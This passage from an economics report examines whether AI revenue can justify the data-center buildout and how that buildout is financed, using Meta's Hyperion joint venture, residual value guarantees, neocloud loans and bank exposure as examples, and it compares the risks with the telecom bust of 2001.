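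Some of the revenue doesn't require economic growth. A company that moves $1 million from wages to AI, or from search ads to chatbot ads, creates AI revenue without any growth. If the existing uses brought in $1.8 trillion entirely in this way, only the $4.2 trillion gap would need new output, which would take about 0.6 of a percentage point of GDP growth a year. Savings don't raise GDP by themselves. If a factory makes the same cars with fewer people, total output rises only when the workers it no longer needs produce something else.

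Customers also have to gain, so AI must add more to output than AI companies collect in revenue. If AI added $6.9 trillion to output and AI companies collected $6 trillion of it, everyone else would keep only 13% of the benefit. If customers insisted on keeping half, AI would have to add $12 trillion, or about 1.7 percentage points of growth a year. Crawford's figure of one percentage point is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, though it rests on a rather optimistic assumption about how much AI companies can charge.

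(The National made the target look larger with a different comparison. Jassem (2026), in *Just how big is $6 trillion?*, points out that it exceeds the economy of every country except the United States and China. The comparison exaggerates, because GDP leaves out what businesses pay their suppliers.)

Growth has risen by an extra percentage point before, though not often. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by almost 3% a year over the following decade, as businesses put computers and the internet to use. That was one rich country, and its businesses had already been buying computers for decades. The world economy grew by about 4% a year shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, helped greatly by China's industrialization.

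The target gets harder to reach with each year that AI has no large effect on world output. If the extra growth began only in 2029, the world would have three years instead of five to add $6 trillion, and growth would have to be about 1.5 percentage points higher each year.

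## What would happen if the revenue fell short

If that growth doesn't come, AI revenue in 2031 could be trillions of dollars below what Bain's calculation requires. Optimists expect companies to respond by building less, while Gartner expects owners to write off much of what they have built. Both could be right about different parts of the spending. The damage would depend on how much companies had spent by then and whose money they had used.

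### Who has paid so far

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for their data centers mostly out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 2026 to be the first year in which their capital spending exceeds their combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before capital spending). In March, Tunguz put their capital spending lower, at 90% of operating cash flow, up from a historical average of 40%.

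The same companies' bond sales rose from an average of $20 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 to $96 billion in 2025, and Tunguz expected $159 billion in 2026. By November the Bank of England expected more than $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all the bonds that investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) will sell this year, and about two-fifths of the capital spending that Bain expects from the hyperscalers in 2026.

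Outside investors, such as property developers, infrastructure funds and private credit funds (which lend investors' money but aren't banks), are also paying for data centers that the hyperscalers rent. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion cost of hyperscalers' new computing needs from 2025 through 2028. Debt would make up about 40% of the total, and private credit funds would provide most of that debt, around $800 billion.

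### How one data center is financed

Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a 2 GW data center being built for Meta in Louisiana. Meta, at first the only owner, sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025, against a project worth about $30 billion. Debt therefore pays for 90% of the project, while the equivalent figure on Meta's own balance sheet was 25%.

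Meta will be the only tenant. According to findvalue23, in *Study*, Meta's rent starts in June 2029 and is due in full even if construction runs late, though Meta gradually gets credits back. Meta also covers any costs above 105% of the budget. Blue Owl and the lenders therefore carry little of the risk that the project is late or too expensive.

Lenders wanted 20 years of rent, but Meta didn't want to commit to one site for that long. They compromised on five four-year leases, the last ending in 2049, when the bond matures. Meta can leave at the end of any of them. If it does, Beignet offers the site for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

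Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed minimum is $22 billion, and the site sells for only $12 billion. (Both numbers are invented.) Meta pays the other $10 billion. Blue Owl probably loses most of its investment, but the lenders recover up to $22 billion of what Beignet still owes them. They would lose heavily only if Meta couldn't pay.

Meta's guarantee covers only the first 16 years and caps Meta's payment at an amount that falls over time, according to *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* (2026). If Meta left in the remaining four years before the bond matures, the lenders would have only the site itself from which to recover whatever Beignet still owed.

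At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power for 2 GW cost about $26 billion, and the computing equipment costs another $56 billion. The $30 billion project therefore seems to leave out the chips, which Meta would have to pay for in some other way. If the chips became obsolete early, Meta's shareholders would bear the loss before Beignet's lenders did. The lenders face a longer-term risk, because a building designed for today's chips could be expensive to adapt to those of the 2040s.

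Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. The extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta pays it through its rent. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. American rules require a company to record such an obligation only when it is probable, a threshold put at about 70%. Meta will have to either renew the lease or honor the guarantee, but neither is likely enough on its own to meet that threshold. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". He also cites the rating agency Moody's, which found that the hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of them off their balance sheets.

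### Who would bear the losses

Companies could cancel spending they haven't yet committed to, which is most of the spending forecasters expect. Lee and Greenbaum's model projects $7.6 trillion of AI spending from 2026 through 2031, about $6.8 trillion of it after this year. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Even if the whole $4 trillion were for AI equipment still to be delivered, which is far from true, the remaining $2.8 trillion would be uncommitted.

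Canceling would still hurt chipmakers, builders and power companies that had expanded to meet the demand. It could also slow the whole economy. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to average 3.6% of American GDP a year, so halving it would remove spending worth 1.8% of GDP. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he says in Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*. That is probably too strong, since the United States imports much of the equipment and some of the money would have gone into other investments.

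When a hyperscaler has paid for a data center with its own cash, its shareholders bear the loss, and they can bear a large one. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology stocks, lost more than $4 trillion of market value. That is more than the $3.5 trillion of write-downs that Gartner warned were possible. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England found that the damage to other markets was limited.

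Shareholders who have borrowed pose a greater risk, because they may have to sell other assets to repay their loans. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that hedge funds' stock positions and margin loans now equal about 15% of advanced economies' GDP. The Bank of England fears that in a worse market fall such investors would also sell government bonds.

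When debt has paid for most of a data center, the owners' stake can absorb only a small loss before the lenders lose money too. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks 70% to 80% debt is common for the buildings and power supply. The table shows what happens to a site that cost $100 million if nobody has guaranteed its value.

| Share paid with debt | Loss if value falls 30% | Loss if value falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
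| 25% | Owners $30 million, lenders nothing | Owners $50 million, lenders nothing |
| 75% | Owners $25 million, lenders $5 million | Owners $25 million, lenders $25 million |
| 90% | Owners $10 million, lenders $20 million | Owners $10 million, lenders $40 million |

A fall in income could leave Beignet unable to pay its lenders in full even before anyone sells the site. It expects to take in about 1.15 times what it owes them, according to 许, so its income would be too low to cover the payments if it fell by more than 13%.

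Lenders to neoclouds are more exposed than Beignet's, because neoclouds' customers are often weaker than Meta and the loans often depend on chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, borrowed $2.6 billion in August to buy computing equipment. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). If CoreWeave repaid in equal installments, it would still owe at least 40% of the loan when the average contract ended. It would then have to find new customers for three-year-old chips, which would be easy in a shortage like the present one but hard in a glut.

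In some cases a stronger company has agreed to take the loss. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, reports that Google backed Anthropic's leases on data centers in Kentucky and that such a guarantee can also secure rights to the computing capacity. The guarantee moves the loss from lenders to Google's shareholders.

### Whether the banks are safe

By Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through structures like Hyperion's, and banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. If the sites lost 30% of their value, lenders would lose between 7% and 22% of their money at the debt levels he describes. Banks would lose roughly $50 billion to $180 billion. Even if American banks held all of the banks' portion of the debt, the higher loss would equal about 7% of their roughly $2.5 trillion of equity.

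That would be painful but not a repeat of 2008, unless a few banks held most of the debt or other loans went bad at the same time. Banks also lend to private credit funds, so some of the funds' losses could reach the banks. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks nobody can yet say whether a bust would resemble 2001, when stocks crashed but banks survived, or 2008, because nobody has mapped who holds the risk. He does see one important difference from 2008. Before that crisis, investment vehicles financed long-term mortgages with short-term borrowing and collapsed when lenders wouldn't renew it, whereas Hyperion's bond lasts as long as its leases.

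The International Monetary Fund (IMF) worries more about links between AI companies. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by IMF economists Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), describes a review of 14 deals since 2023. Investors, led by the hyperscalers, provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt to weaker AI companies in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. This figure is separate from Van Nieuwerburgh's $1.4 trillion, which is debt. If an AI developer failed, a cloud company that owned shares in it would lose a customer and an investment at the same time. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", according to Stan.

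Vamvakidis and Wu also report that in the Fund's adverse scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up below regulatory capital limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. They want regulators to limit how much banks can lend to AI companies and private credit. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and finds it increasingly likely that stress in one area will spread to another, but it also finds that the British financial system has been resilient so far. Both institutions warn about how a correction could spread, but neither forecasts one.

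### Cancellations and credit in late 2026

Cancellations have risen, but from a low level. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that money would have paid for about 1.6 GW, or 1% of the capacity Bain expects the world to add by 2030. The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) cites a count of at least 47 major American projects that developers delayed or canceled during the year.

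Counts of canceled data centers are weak evidence of falling demand, because a developer who cancels over local opposition or a missing grid connection may still have had customers waiting. Likewise, the $5 billion cut to Microsoft's spending plan came from neoclouds that were late finishing data centers for it, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

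Lenders have become choosier, which is a more direct sign of doubt. In November QTS, a data center operator backed by the investment firm Blackstone, cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-written note based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that some investors wanted a higher interest rate and that others couldn't buy much more because QTS had already borrowed from the same market several times. QTS could apparently have raised the full amount by offering a higher rate.

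A month earlier, *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) described lenders as skittish. The borrower, which was raising money for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway, had to offer high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings. *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* (Campbell) reported that even a deal linked to Jane Street, a rich trading firm that buys a lot of computing, had gone badly in September.

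These deals are tiny compared with the $305 billion of bonds that the hyperscalers are selling. Investors evidently still trust the largest companies. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) found over the summer that investors priced Hyperion's bond more like government debt than AI debt. It also reports that an analyst who had worried about many loans falling due at once was less concerned because bond sales like Hyperion's had pushed back the repayment dates. If credit tightens further, neoclouds and smaller developers will probably have to stop building before hyperscalers do.

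### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable across continents because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the boom took about 1.1% of American GDP a year. Railroads took 2.2% at their peak, from 1870 to 1890. The AI buildout would be more than three times as large as the telecom boom, relative to the economy.

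Global Crossing, which had built one of the largest fiber networks, went bankrupt in January 2002, reporting $22 billion of assets and $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. WorldCom failed that July with about $41 billion of debt, and most of its bondholders recovered around 36 cents on the dollar, though accounting fraud made its collapse worse. Telecom companies' capital spending in the United States roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. But the 2001 recession was mild, and the banking system held up.

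Circular financing happened then too. Lucent and other equipment makers lent startups money to buy their equipment, and when the startups failed, the lenders lost both the loans and future sales.

The hyperscalers are in a much stronger position than Global Crossing was. Tunguz's figures imply that they bring in about $640 billion of operating cash a year, much of it from businesses that existed before the AI boom. Their chips are also in heavy use, while telecom companies were using perhaps 5% of their fiber in 2002.

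After a bust, a data center would lose its usefulness sooner than fiber or railroad track. Fiber stayed useful, and in 2011 the network company Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt. Railroad track can last even longer. But if computing equipment lasts five years and the rest of a data center lasts 20, a $41 billion site would have only about $10 billion of useful buildings and power supply left after five years. Anyone who then bought the site cheaply would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on new chips before it could earn much again.

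A glut of chips would also end sooner than the glut of fiber did. Unused cable stayed in the ground for years and kept prices low. If companies stopped buying chips, most of the surplus would be obsolete within about five years, and the companies that survived could raise prices again.
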